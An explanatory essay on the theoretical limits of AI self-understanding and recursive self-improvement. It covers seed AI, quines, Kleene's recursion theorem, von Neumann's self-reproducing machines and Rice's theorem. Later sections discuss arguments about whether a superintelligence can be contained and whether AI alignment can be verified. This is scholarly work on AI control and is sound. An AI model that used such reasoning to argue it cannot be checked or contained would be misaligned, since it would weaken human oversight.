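# Theoretical limits on a program fully understanding and improving itself

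## The idea of an AI that reads and rewrites its own code

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. The idea is nearly as old as research on artificial intelligence. The best-known version is a program that reads its own source code, works out what each part does, replaces the parts it can improve, and then repeats the process as the improved program. Several results in logic and computer science seem to limit such a program. Some restrict what a program can prove about itself, and others restrict what any algorithm can find out about other programs. There is also evidence that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Most of the mathematical results clearly limit complete self-understanding, but whether they limit self-improvement is much less clear, and much of the dispute is about that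 question.

### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The argument doesn't require the machine to examine its own workings. It could design its successor from scratch, using general knowledge, as engineers design aircraft.

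*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents Good's argument alongside a 1966 forecast by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, with the machine improving "both itself and its model of itself". The idea therefore included a self-model early on, though Minsky's forecast did not specify what that model would contain.

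In May 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a long design document called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. His announcement, preserved as the Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, describes a "seed" AI as "one that can understand and rewrite its own source code". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought the most likely future was one in which a single seed AI very quickly improves itself to superintelligence. That prediction assumed low recalcitrance, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later term for a system's resistance to having its intelligence increased.

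A year later, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a more careful account in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and tried to distinguish it from earlier cases of accelerating progress. Human culture accelerates because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains that acquire it stay much the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, each gain also raises the intelligence of whatever produces the gains.

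Yudkowsky expected that a feeble AI would understand only small parts of itself, mostly where programmers had supplied clear measures of performance, and that the programmers would do nearly all the useful work for a long time. He wrote that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would proceed. Later summaries left out some of this caution. An entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its code "without human intervention", a condition that his own definition does not include.

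### A sense for code

Yudkowsky argued that a machine would find programming easier than people do, partly because it would have access to its own workings. People can reflect on their thoughts, but they cannot observe their individual neurons, watch a memory form, or see how their attention is divided. A program can open the file that contains its own source code. Computers can also record what they execute and copy data without loss, so a mind running on one could in principle inspect and alter itself at any level.

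Yudkowsky's answer also involved perception. The human visual cortex picks out edges, surfaces and objects before any deliberate thought begins, but no part of the brain does the same for code. He therefore compared the human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. A seed AI could have what he called a codic modality, a built-in sense for code like human sight. With that sense, it might beat humans at programming well before it matched them in general intelligence.

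Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, had already tried to describe what such a sense would do. A human reading a tic-tac-toe program goes line by line, recalls what each kind of line does, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. A codic cortex would present all the code at once, up to the limits of working memory, with features such as modularity or an unchecked pointer already visible. He suggested that one way to achieve this was to simulate each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones and build a statistical picture of its effect. The codic cortex would perceive code, while other parts of the mind would write it.

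The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* was an early sceptical reply to the proposal. It argues that much of the low-level work in programming is bookkeeping, which computers do faster than people. The hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program has to model, which takes the whole of a general intelligence. A special organ for code is therefore unlikely to make programming much easier than everything else the mind does. A human-level AI might also know as much about how AI works as the average human does, "which is nothing".

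The distinction between bookkeeping and design is fair, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. A single mind can be much better at some tasks than others (people recognise faces effortlessly and multiply badly), so general intelligence and a special gift for code could coexist. The remark about the average human is a stronger point, because having access to code is different from knowing what to do with it. The same question of know-how applies to a more recent version of Yudkowsky's hope. An article in Scientific American observes that current AI systems could in principle read their own documentation, logs and code and propose changes faster than any engineering team. One version of LessWrong's *Seed AI* conceded that self-rewriting may be much harder for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training.

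### What "understanding its own code" can mean

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* lists four steps that a mind must take in order: represent a thing, notice which representations make sense and which are noise, understand what the thing is for, and invent. These steps describe how a mind might develop. The mathematical limits are easier to locate after separating four questions that a program would have to answer about its code: what the text is, what the code will do, whether it has some given property, and which change would make it better. A small sorting program can illustrate all four.

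```
repeat
    swapped = no
    for each neighbouring pair (a, b) in the list
        if a > b
            exchange a and b
            swapped = yes
until swapped = no
```

The program goes through a list of numbers, swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until it completes a pass without a swap.

Having the text is the least demanding kind of self-knowledge. Another program can store these seven lines, copy them or count their characters without understanding sorting, and it could do the same if the lines were a meaningless jumble that happened to run. Computability theory allows a program to have a full copy of its own text, so complete self-knowledge in this sense is possible and easy to get, but it is not much use alone. A program that rewrites code also needs that code to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow its parts and their purposes.

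Predicting what the code will do is harder. On the list 3, 1, 2, the first pass exchanges 3 with 1 and then 3 with 2, giving 1, 2, 3. The second pass exchanges nothing, so the program stops. One way to predict this is to run the program or work through its steps on paper. There is also a shortcut for finding the number of passes, which is to count the larger numbers that come before each number, take the highest count and add one. Here the highest count is one, so the program makes two passes. Many programs have no known shortcut, so predicting what they will do means doing the same work the program would have done. No general method can determine in advance whether that work will ever end.

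Deciding whether the code has a given property is different again, because the question usually covers infinitely many inputs. No number of test runs can prove that the program sorts every list, but a short argument can. Each exchange removes exactly one out-of-order pair, and a finite list contains finitely many such pairs, so the program must stop. It stops only after a pass without exchanges, when every number is no greater than the one to its right, which means the list is in order. The program loses no numbers, because it only exchanges them.

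If one character is changed so that the fourth line reads "if a ≥ b", the program also exchanges equal neighbours and never stops on a list that contains a repeated number. A tester who used only lists of distinct numbers would miss the error, but a reader who followed the argument would see where it fails, because exchanging two equal numbers removes no out-of-order pair. Understanding is supposed to have roughly this advantage over testing.

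The sense of understanding that matters most for self-improvement is knowing which change would improve the code, and it does not follow from the other senses. Each pass puts the largest remaining number in its final place, so the next pass can stop one place earlier. On a list of 1,000 numbers with the smallest at the end, this change cuts the comparisons from 999,000 to 499,500. Someone who has followed the proof might well spot it. Merge sort, a different method that splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them, needs at most about 9,000 comparisons for a list of the same length, but nothing in the seven lines would lead a reader to it. On a list already in order, however, a standard merge sort makes about 5,000 comparisons, while the original stops after 999. Whether a change is an improvement therefore depends on which lists are being sorted and what is being measured.

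An improver can also work without proving that the program sorts every list. It can make a random change, time both versions on a thousand lists and keep the faster one. Evolution did something like this, and Yudkowsky described it as design and test with the intelligence set to zero. The method is slow and guarantees nothing, but it does produce improvements.

Theorems limit what can be guaranteed about self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats improvement as reaching a threshold on a score that depends only on what a program computes. If some programs reach the threshold and others do not, no algorithm that always halts with an answer can decide, for every program, whether it does. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds a related limit on gates, which are automatic procedures that accept or reject proposed changes. In the fully general case, no gate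 that always finishes can both reject every non-improvement and accept every improvement. Such a gate is possible once the system limits how long each evaluation may run and how many proposals it considers, but the guarantee then covers only the limited score that the gate measures.

### Halting, and the difference between all programs and one

All of these results treat a program as a finite string of symbols, which another program can take as input. Compilers and virus scanners both take programs as input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, now called a universal machine, can take a description of any other machine together with an input and do whatever that machine would have done. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, apart from its finite memory. This is why software can examine and run other software, including itself.

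The same fact makes the halting problem unsolvable. The problem is to determine, from the text of a program and an input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Running the program isn't enough, since one that is still running after a year may stop a minute later. Turing proved a result of this kind in the same 1936 paper, and the usual modern proof is short.

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Another program, D, could then take the text of a program and use H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about D. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

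The argument rules out every candidate for H, because building D requires only a copy of that candidate. It does not apply to a checker that may output "don't know", or to one that handles only certain kinds of program. A paragraph of reasoning settled whether the sorter above halts, for every possible list.

Rice's theorem extends the halting result to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. "Returns every list in ascending order" is semantic, and the original sorter shares it with merge sort. Syntactic properties belong to the text, such as its length or whether it contains the sign ">", and a program can check these by scanning. Speed is not semantic in this sense, because two programs can compute the same thing at very different rates. The two sorters therefore get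 the same score in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, even though one makes about a hundred times as many comparisons as the other on a badly ordered list. Improvements in efficiency need a separate argument because Rice's theorem doesn't cover them.

The same distinction applies to the codic modality, Yudkowsky's proposed sense for code. He wanted it to perceive the recursive and the iterative program for the Fibonacci numbers as "the same piece of code". No algorithm can recognise this kind of semantic sameness for every pair of programs, but he did not ask for that. He warned that a modality which handled any possible program equally well was probably extracting the wrong information. Human vision, past the first layer of the retina, works only on the orderly scenes that people actually meet and would be useless on random pixels, and he expected the codic modality to be specialised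 in the same way. The theorems do not rule out this more modest proposal. Whether the code a self-improving AI has to deal with would be orderly enough is an empirical question, and in his 2002 paper he mostly assumed, rather than argued, that it would be.

His warning reflects the fact that these theorems are worst-case results. They rule out a single procedure that answers correctly for all programs, but they do not make any particular program unknowable. For one program and one yes-or-no question, a correct procedure always exists, because either the procedure that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is right. Finding out which can still be very hard. For example, a few lines of code can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop on finding one. That program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and the conjecture, which dates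 from 1742, went unresolved for more than two and a half centuries.

A self-improving system falls between the two cases. It has to judge more than one program, since every candidate successor is new, but it doesn't have to judge every possible program. It can consider only candidates it can analyse, much as a careful programming team rejects code that nobody on the team understands. It then misses any improvements outside that set, and none of the theorems in this section shows how large that loss would be.

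Before 2015, the philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientists J. Storrs Hall and Matt Mahoney, and others had separately raised objections to recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected these objections in a broad catalogue, ranging from the physics of computation to the logic of self-reference. A shorter version, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, repeats most of it nearly word for word. The catalogue is a survey and contains little new proof. Yampolskiy lists established theorems alongside conjectures and loose analogies, with hardly any attempt to rank them, so the number of objections is a poor guide to the strength of the case. He called the possibility of recursively self-improving software unproven and did not claim to have refuted it. He thought the debate would probably last until someone found an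 insurmountable obstacle or built a working example.

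## Whether a program can describe and predict itself

In one of the objections he catalogues, Yampolskiy argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, so it has none left to record the model's output. Adding memory does not help, because anything the system can write to becomes part of the system and must be modelled too, which leads to an endless regress of self-models.

Whether the argument works depends on what the system has to model. A program's text normally stays the same while it runs, but the contents of its memory change at every step. The argument fails for the text, because a single line of code can print all of it.

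### A program that prints its own text

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The line of Python code `s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)` prints itself. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The text between the outer quotation marks is a template, which the program stores under the name `s`. The expression `s % s` fills the template's gap, written `%r`, with the template itself, including the quotation marks. It also turns the doubled percent sign outside the gap into a single one. The template supplies `s = ` before the gap and `; print(s % s)` after it, so the output matches the original line character for character.

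The whole program has 41 characters and the template has 21. The program cannot contain a full copy of itself, because any text stored inside it alongside other code must be shorter than the whole program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) conclude from this in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a self-contained program must generate its self-description instead of storing a literal copy. The regress would follow if a literal copy were the only kind of complete description. The quine avoids it by using the template twice, as the pattern to fill in and as the text that fills it.

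A program can compute with its own text as well as print it. If "print(len(s % s))" replaces "print(s % s)", with the same change in the template, the program prints 51, its own length. The change adds five characters in each of two places. Zhang and colleagues note that such doubling is general, since every new function has to appear in both the working part of the program and the description. A complete self-description therefore takes roughly twice the storage, not an infinite amount. On an ordinary computer, a program can usually avoid this duplication by opening its own file.

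The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now called Kleene's recursion theorem, in 1938. One standard version concerns total computable procedures that turn program texts into program texts, where "total" means that the procedure halts with an answer on every input. For every such procedure f, there is a program e that computes the same thing as f(e). If f turns a text into a program that prints that text, then e is a quine. If f turns a text into a program that prints the text's length, then e prints its own length. More generally, a program can perform any computation on its own text that it could perform on another program's text.

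The proof uses the same trick as the quine. For any program text u, let D(u) be the text of a program that runs u with u as its input, then runs the output as a program. Let v be a program that takes u and outputs f(D(u)), and let e be D(v). Running e means running v on its own text, which produces f(D(v)), and then running the result. Since D(v) is e, that result is f(e), so running e runs f(e).

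The theorem also limits automatic rewriting. For any total procedure that rewrites programs, at least one program will compute the same thing after rewriting as before, so no such procedure can improve what every program computes. This restriction is weak, because the unaffected program may be one that nobody wants or one that already does its job perfectly, and the rewritten version may still run much faster.

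### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In December 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured at the University of Illinois on machines that build other machines, and faced a physical version of the regress. Arthur Burks later edited the lectures for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Organisms produce others as complicated as themselves, and through evolution they have produced more complicated ones. But von Neumann observed that a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so it seems that the builder must be more complicated than anything it makes, as machine tools are.

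Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as rigid bars, switches and simple muscles. Its constructor takes a coded description of any machine and builds that machine, using up the description. Its copier takes any description and produces two copies. A controller runs the constructor and copier in the right order. The machine also carries a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of the description itself.

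To reproduce, the controller makes the copier duplicate the description. The constructor then uses one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and separates it from the parent. Burks notes that the parent loses its own description this way, and that making one more copy would leave both machines able to reproduce.

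The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine's constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Von Neumann explained that the design isn't circular, because he had defined a constructor and a copier that work for any machine before he chose their combination as the machine to build.

The machine can also carry an extra component that plays no part in reproduction. If the description of that component changes at random, the offspring inherits the altered version and passes it on. If the change affects the description of the constructor, copier or controller instead, the offspring is usually sterile. Von Neumann concluded that machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only simpler machines, while those above the minimum can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex, and the process "can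 become explosive". He guessed that the minimum was "in the millions" for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said that he had no good estimate and that nobody yet knew how to measure complexity.

The number depends heavily on what counts as reproduction. Crystals grow more of their own structure, as von Neumann noted. *von Neumann and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, quotes a simpler example that Burks gave in 1970. On a grid where a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, a single lit cell reproduces itself in the cells around it. Burks proposed to rule out such cases by requiring the machine to also be a universal computer.

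The ability to build any machine may be too strong a requirement for self-reproduction. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento (1995) writes that von Neumann left open how little organisation self-reproduction needs, and that Christopher Langton later showed it doesn't need this ability. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* argues that von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity needed for evolution rather than for copying alone, which is trivial. His design refutes the idea that machines can only build simpler machines, but it does not establish a critical number of parts.

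### The contrary program

A program that has its own text can also defeat predictions about itself. Suppose a predictor P takes the text of any program, always finishes, and predicts whether the program will print "yes" or "no". By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that obtains its own text, runs P on it and prints the opposite of P's answer, so P is wrong about C.

The argument resembles the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but it doesn't involve a program that runs forever, because C stops soon after P does. An outsider can predict C by running P on C and reversing the answer. That method will be wrong about another program, which runs the method on its own text and prints the opposite. Every predictor is therefore wrong about at least one program, which some other predictor can get right.

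Anyone with enough time can predict C by running it. A deadline makes the limit on prediction exact. Suppose we ask what a program will have printed after 1,000,000 steps, with "nothing yet" as a third possible answer. This question always has an answer, which anyone can find by running the program for that many steps.

Suppose a predictor could give the right answer for every program within 900,000 steps. A contrary program could run the predictor on its own text, print something different from the prediction, and still finish before the million-step deadline, as long as fetching the text and reversing the answer take at most 100,000 steps. The predictor would then be wrong about that program. The same construction works for other deadlines, so no predictor can be right about every program and also consistently faster than the programs it predicts, apart from the small margin a contrary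 program needs for its own work.

A program can still predict itself correctly if it is not designed to contradict the prediction. For example, it can print "the next word will be yes" and then print "yes". A self-improving system falls between these two cases, because it uses predictions about itself to decide what to change. If it predicts that it will make an error on some input and then fixes the error, the prediction turns out false. The prediction was still useful, because the system needed a description of how it would behave if nothing changed.

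In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) shows that the contrary argument does not depend on computers. He considers any device that observes, predicts or remembers something about the universe that contains it, and represents the device by two functions on the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup function gives the device's configuration in each history, and the conclusion function gives its final yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, there is a setup with which the device correctly answers "Does the quantity have this value?" in every history that includes that setup.

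No device can infer its own conclusion. If the question is whether the device's answer will be "no", a correct device would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". Wolpert also gives a physical version. In a deterministic universe, all the states in which a computer displays "yes" at noon evolve into a particular set of states at one o'clock. At noon, the computer is asked whether the universe will be outside that set at one. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside. Either answer is wrong, even if someone loaded the correct answer into the computer's program beforehand.

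The proof assumes very little about physics or computing power, and would apply even to a machine that could solve the halting problem. But it assumes that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about, and that it must answer correctly in every history consistent with the setup. For any given quantity, a device that infers it is still mathematically possible. Wolpert remarks that these limits often don't matter, because people usually want answers to particular questions, not all of them.

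Adding a second device only partly solves the problem, because two devices whose setups can be chosen independently cannot each infer the other's conclusion. If they could, some setup of the first device would make it give the same answer as the second, and some setup of the second would make it give the opposite answer to the first. Both cannot happen together. A system could therefore have a separate machine predict it, but the two could not both have this kind of guaranteed knowledge of each other. Wolpert's later restatement, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), puts control in the same framework as observation, prediction and recall.

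### Knowing the state of a running program

The regress argument is stronger when applied to the contents of memory during a run. A machine with three bits of memory has eight possible states. If it uses two bits to record its current state, the record has only four possible values, so it cannot distinguish all eight states. If it uses all three, no memory is left for anything else. Adding memory does not solve the problem, because it also increases the number of possible states. Writing the record also changes the state being recorded.

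In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that a measuring apparatus cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. He assumed that the system can be in different states while the apparatus is in the same one. The apparatus's reading is part of its own state, so the reading is the same for all of those system states. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they are deterministic.

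Breuer's theorem concerns a system's exact knowledge of its own whole present state. It allows a system to record an earlier state, or the state of the parts that are not doing the recording. A laptop that hibernates, for example, saves its working memory to disk, and engineers examine similar snapshots after a program crashes. The laptop's snapshot leaves out the disk that holds it and is out of date as soon as the laptop resumes. Such records still cover most of what a programmer would want, because a program rarely needs a record of its whole present state to find out why one of its routines is slow.

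In *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on the mind, the economist Friedrich Hayek made the much broader claim that no apparatus can fully explain another of its own complexity, and that the human brain can therefore never fully explain its own workings. He held that explaining something involves classifying it, and that an apparatus for classifying objects must be more complex than the objects. An apparatus that sorts things by every combination of ten yes-or-no properties, for example, needs 1,024 different responses.

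Yampolskiy has a similar worry. He suggests that a system might lose the ability to analyse itself as it becomes more complex, and gives the example of a squirrel, which can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The squirrel is weak evidence, however. Squirrels also fail to understand things much simpler than brains, so their failure to understand their own brains may have nothing to do with self-reference.

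Hayek's argument assumes that an explanation needs a separate response for every case it covers, but computers can avoid this. A short interpreter can run programs much longer and more complex than itself, given their text and enough memory, and a proof of a few sentences can show that a sorting program works on infinitely many lists. Hayek distinguished explaining the principle on which something works from explaining its behaviour in full detail, and thought that only the detailed explanation of the brain was impossible. Improving a program often requires only the principle. For example, someone can replace a slow sorting method with a faster one without being able to list everything the program will ever do.

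### Predicting a computation without running it

Yampolskiy also claims that an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first." This is false as a general rule. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000,000 one at a time performs about a billion additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total in three operations. A system that found this loop in its own code could use the formula to predict the result without running the loop. It could then replace the loop with the formula to compute the total much faster.

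The claim is much closer to true for what the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible processes. Finding out what such a process does takes about as much work as carrying it out. His best-known candidate is Rule 30, a rule for colouring rows of cells. The first row is white except for one black cell. The colour of each cell in later rows depends on the three cells above it. The cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black.

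With 1 for black and 0 for white, the next four rows are 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The middle cells of the first five rows are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the sequence continues with no obvious pattern. The natural way to find the millionth middle cell is to compute all the rows before it.

Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one. Whether Rule 30 is irreducible was still an open question in 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth middle cell takes work at least proportional to n. The deadline argument proves that no shortcut works for all programs, but it doesn't show which ordinary programs lack one. Some of a given AI system's processes may be like the sum and others like Rule 30, and neither Yampolskiy nor the general theorems give a way to tell how many of each there are.

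A system can also learn a good deal about a process that has no shortcut. It can run a copy of the process on test inputs, possibly on faster hardware, and look at the result before changing anything. It may also be able to prove general facts about the process without predicting each step. For example, it follows directly from Rule 30 that black cells can spread by at most one cell per row on either side. An improver checking that a routine will never write outside its own part of memory needs a general fact like this and doesn't have to know everything the routine will do.

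### A program that simulates itself for a limited time

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates itself. Their procedure takes the text of any program and simulates it for at most T steps, where T is fixed. By the theorem, there is a program that behaves exactly like a simulation of itself for at most T steps. The limit ensures that the procedure always halts. Without it, the program would begin by simulating itself, as would each simulated copy, and this would go on forever. Here the regress does occur, using up time as well as memory.

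The program also has an evaluator, which assesses the record of the simulated run, and a modifier, which uses that assessment to rewrite the program's text. Running the program produces a successor, which can simulate, evaluate and modify itself in turn. If the simulated run is limited to T steps, the evaluator can always finish, but it may miss an error that would appear later.

A program that simulates its entire self from the beginning faces a further difficulty, because the simulated copy is busy with the same simulation. Each simulated step takes at least one real step, so simulating the first 1,000,000 steps takes more than 1,000,000 steps, and the copy reaches that limit before it has finished. If each simulated step takes 100 real ones, the first copy simulates about 10,000 steps of the copy inside it, which simulates about 100 steps of the next, which simulates about one. The record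 ends before any copy evaluates or rewrites anything. The program would learn more by simulating only the part that does its ordinary work, such as sorting a test list.

Zhang and colleagues use this construction to propose an "introspection threshold", modelled on von Neumann's. Stated informally, the idea is that AI systems below some critical level of self-modelling accumulate errors or stop improving, while systems above it keep making real gains. They prove two related theorems, but neither establishes this idea.

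One theorem shows that a program with a certain introspective design can reach any other program text through a finite series of rewrites. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change. The program goes through possible texts in order of length, stores the target when it comes to it, and then outputs it. The reachable texts include those of excellent programs, but the program in the proof has no way of recognising an excellent program when it reaches one.

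The other theorem concerns systems that can compute and carry out any prescribed edit to their own code. Unless something outside the system supplies the code, such a system must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for expanding that description, as a quine does. In practice, an operating system often supplies the code. Zhang and colleagues accept this exception, but they count a system that gets its code this way as dependent on outside support and therefore below the threshold. They also place blind mutation below the threshold and link it to von Neumann's degenerative machines. This fits poorly with von Neumann's lectures, where random changes to the description give the machine heritable variation.

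Even without these difficulties, the theorems would not prove the conjecture. The conjecture is that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with the introspective design, but Zhang and colleagues show only that a system needs that design to be able to make every possible edit. A system that could rewrite only some of its code might still improve for a long time. They have no scale for measuring the critical level of self-modelling, and they leave open whether the transition would be sharp or gradual. They describe their view that current language models remain below the threshold as an assessment of how those models are built, and it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

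## Rice's theorem and what it rules out

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text, but Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis, limits what any general method can determine from a program's text about what the program computes. The theorem does not show that machines cannot understand or predict themselves, though several writers on AI cite it as a reason why they can't.

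### The theorem and its proof

The function a program computes specifies the output for each input, or that there is none because the program runs forever. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on this function. Rice's theorem states that if at least one program has a semantic property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can take the text of any program and always halt with the correct answer about whether the program has the property. Rice (1953) stated the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for the sets of numbers that programs can output. The modern version is usually stated for functions.

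"Never outputs 0" is a semantic property. A program has it if no input makes the program output 0. A program that always runs forever has the property, and one that outputs 0 on every input lacks it. Suppose a checker could decide this for every program. Given any program M and any input w, someone could write a new program that ignores its own input and does this:

```
run M on w
output 0
```

If M halts on w, the new program outputs 0 on every input, so it lacks the property. If M runs forever on w, the new program never reaches its last line and outputs nothing, so it has the property. The checker's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. Writing the new program only requires copying M and w into a template, not running it. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

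The proof works for any other semantic property if the last line of the template is changed. If a program that always runs forever lacks the property, the line becomes "do whatever Q would do with the input", where Q is some program that has the property. The new program then has the property exactly when M halts on w. If a program that always runs forever has the property, Q is instead a program that lacks it, and the new program has the property exactly when M doesn't halt on w.

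Finding violations is easier than ruling them out. Rice proved that a procedure can list every program that breaks a rule by outputting 0 on some input. It runs all programs on all inputs in rotation, a few more steps each time, and lists a program once it outputs 0. But his results also imply that no procedure, even with unlimited time, can list all the programs that never output 0 without also listing one that does.

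A checker can determine a program's syntactic properties from its text, but they are often a poor guide to its behaviour. For example, `print(5 - 5)` outputs 0 even though its text contains no 0, and `print(10)` contains a 0 but outputs 10.

A checker that reads only a program's text can still guarantee a semantic property if passing the check implies that property. Suppose the checker accepts only programs in which every output passes through a final line that replaces 0 with 1. It can confirm this by reading the text, and no program it accepts ever outputs 0. Rice's theorem rules out classifying every program correctly, and this checker rejects many programs that never output 0 but lack the line. Adding the line to one of those programs doesn't change what it computes, so every function that never gives 0 has at least one program that passes the check.

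### From all programs to one program

The argument for limited self-understanding starts from the premise that an AI is a program, which is true of any AI that runs on a digital computer. A second premise is that understanding oneself includes knowing whether one will ever do certain things, such as issue a forbidden command. Whether a program will do such a thing is often a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide it for every program. The conclusion is that the AI cannot determine whether it has such a property itself.

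Rice's theorem rules out methods that decide a nontrivial property of behavior for every program, but some programs can still establish such properties of themselves. For example, suppose a program passes all its outputs through a line that replaces 0 with 1. It can obtain its own text, check that every output passes through that line, and correctly report that it never outputs 0.

Yampolskiy writes that "for any arbitrarily chosen program it is impossible to test" whether it has a property such as being very intelligent. This is true if it means that no single test works for every program, which is what Rice proved. But it can also be misread as saying that nobody can test a particular program once it has been chosen. Yampolskiy was discussing a search through the space of all programs, where the candidates are arbitrary, and in the same passage he accepts that programs designed with a specific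 goal avoid the problem.

The LessWrong post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* takes the stronger reading of the theorem and claims that an agent cannot reliably determine how it makes decisions, even from its own source code. A commenter gives the usual reply that people can still prove things about specific programs, such as that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts. Rice had made the same concession in his paper: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

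In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used computability theory to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that a similar argument would make every program unpredictable, including one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues about how much Rice's theorem can settle.

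Even a single program can raise infinitely many questions that no general method can answer. An interpreter, for example, is one fixed program, but no general method can decide which inputs it halts on, since that would settle the halting problem for every program it can run. Similarly, an AI that runs any code its users supply cannot have a method that correctly predicts, for every request, whether it will finish.

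*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) concludes from results like Rice's theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. That is reasonable if it means that some questions about the system have no general answer. Other questions about the same system can be easy. For example, an interpreter that replaces every 0 with 1 before output never outputs 0, whatever code it runs.

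A proof about the current program does not automatically carry over to its successors, so self-modification brings back part of the general problem. If a system can rewrite itself into any program, its possible successors include the two-line template for every M and w, and no method can judge them all correctly.

The system can avoid this by limiting its changes. Suppose every output passes through a line of code that replaces 0 with 1, and the system can rewrite anything except that line and the code that routes outputs through it. Then no successor will ever output 0, and nobody needs to analyse the rest of the code. This works because a simple filter can enforce the property on any program. No comparable filter can turn a bad chess program into a good one, so judging whether a successor is better is harder than keeping it within such a rule.

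### The finite-memory reply

Rice's theorem concerns programs that can use as much memory as they need, but every real computer has a finite amount. If a computer receives no outside input and can be in only n different states, within n steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same steps forever. A three-bit machine that is still running after eight steps, for example, will never stop. Similar reasoning makes it possible in principle to decide whether a finite machine ever outputs 0.

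The number of states makes this hopeless as a general method. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and therefore 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. A checker that examined a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36. Many programs halt or repeat a state much sooner, but a program that uses the whole kilobyte as a counter can go through nearly every state before doing either.

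The checker also needs more memory than the machine it checks, because it has to simulate the machine and count the steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) write in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that establishing a property of any finite computer would take a much larger computer, which would in turn need an even larger one. This overstates the memory needed, since counting to 2^8192 takes about one extra kilobyte, so a little over two kilobytes is enough to check one run of a one-kilobyte machine. But the machine cannot do this within its own memory, so the finite-memory reply helps an outside observer more than a program trying to understand itself.

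### Building only systems that halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether a judge program would approve every output of an arbitrary AI model. Instead of analysing arbitrary models, they propose that designers build models only from a finite set of components and operations already proved to have the desired property. A layer of an ordinary neural network, for example, performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and always finishes, so a stack of a hundred layers always finishes too.

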